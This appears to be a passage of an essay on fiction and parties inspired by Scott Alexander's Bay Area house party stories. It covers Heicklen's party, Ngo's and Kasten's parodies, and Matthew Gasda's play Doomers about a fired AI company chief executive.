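In the summer of 2023, before "Son Of Bride" came out, Ricki Heicklen threw a party in Berkeley based on the first story. She describes it in *Contra Ngo et al Every Every Bay Area House Party Bay Area* (2024). She didn't live in the Bay Area, so she borrowed a friend's house, which she says already looked like a parody of a Bay Area party house. Sixty people came, according to a prediction market on the attendance. Their name tags showed their LessWrong scores, and coloured wristbands showed their policies on flirting. One co-host dressed as a pilot whale, after the philosopher in *Every* who studies them.

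Most of the other jokes turned rationalist ideas into objects. There were two bowls of punch, one for "contextualizers" and the other for "decouplers or homophobes". Decouplers judge a claim apart from its social context, and contextualizers think doing so is often a way of excusing something nasty. Hundreds of paperclips lay around, a reference to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips converts the world into them.

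Heicklen's favourite moment involved an Orthodox rabbi who had never heard of rationalism or effective altruism. The guests tried to explain, but kept naming more people and books he didn't know. Eventually he said he understood that they gave a tenth of their income to charity, made pilgrimages to conferences, and expected a superhuman power to bring either destruction or universal peace. He said this sounded a little like a cult, which is one of the standard criticisms of their movement. The guests took it as a very good joke, and several of them happily shouted "Yes!!"

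The AI researcher Richard Ngo then turned the party into fiction in *Every Every Bay Area House Party Bay Area House Party* (2024). He borrows Alexander's second-person narration, the movement from guest to guest, the narrator's hopeless flirting and the growing title. His narrator chooses the wristband for people who flirt only with those who don't flirt with themselves. In Heicklen's version of the rule, they flirt with *all* such people, which creates a form of Russell's paradox, because a wearer who doesn't flirt with themselves must do so, and one who does must not. The narrator also wears an amulet reading "Allergic to Talking About AI", and so has the same problem as the narrator of "Son Of Bride".

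Ngo uses more wordplay than Alexander and fewer business plans. His best scene, however, is a deal that Alexander's Bob might have made. A guest is selling paperclip futures, on the theory that the expected number of paperclips in a few decades is astronomical. The narrator buys three trillion and pays with another guest's soul, which is also "incredibly valuable in expectation". A LessWrong commenter worked through the terms and concluded that, for someone selling a soul, the futures were a better deal than a handful of paperclips now.

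At the end, Ngo's narrator decides to write a story about the party and hopes it will inspire another party. Heicklen's account is partly a mock correction of Ngo's. She denies, for instance, that one of the boxes attached to her shirt was necessarily empty, and ends by proposing a prediction market on whether she will host again.

In *Every Bay Area “Walled Compound”*, Dave Kasten thanks Alexander, Ngo and Heicklen, and moves the form to Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. His second-person narrator stays there after a holiday falls through and wanders between short scenes, several of them written to set up a pun. One begins with an American census questionnaire. The narrator jokes to a polling expert about letting bystanders choose the funniest answers, and the expert is horrified. The moral is that it is "better to reign in Hell, than survey Lighthaven", a pun on Milton's "Better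 to reign in Hell, than serve in Heaven".

Kasten leaves out the startup pitches and is gentler than Alexander. In his best scene, a former evangelical spends an hour trying to argue the narrator out of religion with essays they have both read. The narrator stays Jewish but doesn't have the heart to say that arguing about God in pairs over shared texts is very Jewish.

### The firing on stage

Matthew Gasda's play *Doomers* also grew partly out of a party. Kulp (2025) reports in *Sam Altman’s brief firing from OpenAI was so dramatic* that Gasda already had an idea for the play when he spent hours talking to AI insiders about "p(doom)", their half-joking term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It struck him that these people were otherwise like everybody else, but went to work each day on something they thought might destroy civilisation.

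The play opened in New York at the end of January 2025, according to AFP's *New play takes on OpenAI drama and AI's existential questions* (2025). Gasda sets it on the night after a company called MindMesh fires its chief executive, Seth, who complains that he "was fired for creating miracles". In the first act, Seth and his colleagues argue about what to do, and the second act shows the board. Gasda includes stand-ins for D'Angelo and Toner on the board, but adds a version of Yudkowsky, a venture capitalist who thinks AI is only good for pornography, and a young founder on magic mushrooms. He told Kulp that the real directors were "quite opaque", and that a comedy let him invite more people.

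Gasda had to study the social circle that Alexander belongs to and writes about. According to The Information, Gasda read Altman's posts and effective altruist blogs, listened to podcasts about AI and made several trips to San Francisco. He also used Claude and ChatGPT, and credited both in the programme. Claude wrote the speech near the end of the play in which the MindMesh chatbot compares itself to a gardener of Babylon.

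Gasda wanted to show the "human side" of people who hardly believed they had one, so his characters get hungry, feel insecure, and order tacos. Alexander's opening has no such moments because the people involved in the firing never appear in it.

Gasda also had to interest people who had bought a theatre ticket and might not care about OpenAI. In *Doomers Review* (2025), the *New York Times* critic called the play "peculiarly self-indulgent" and complained that it took the audience's interest for granted. "Son Of Bride" does too, but Alexander makes a joke of it, and his subscribers read it within weeks of the firing, while Gasda's audience saw the play more than a year later in a small Manhattan art gallery.
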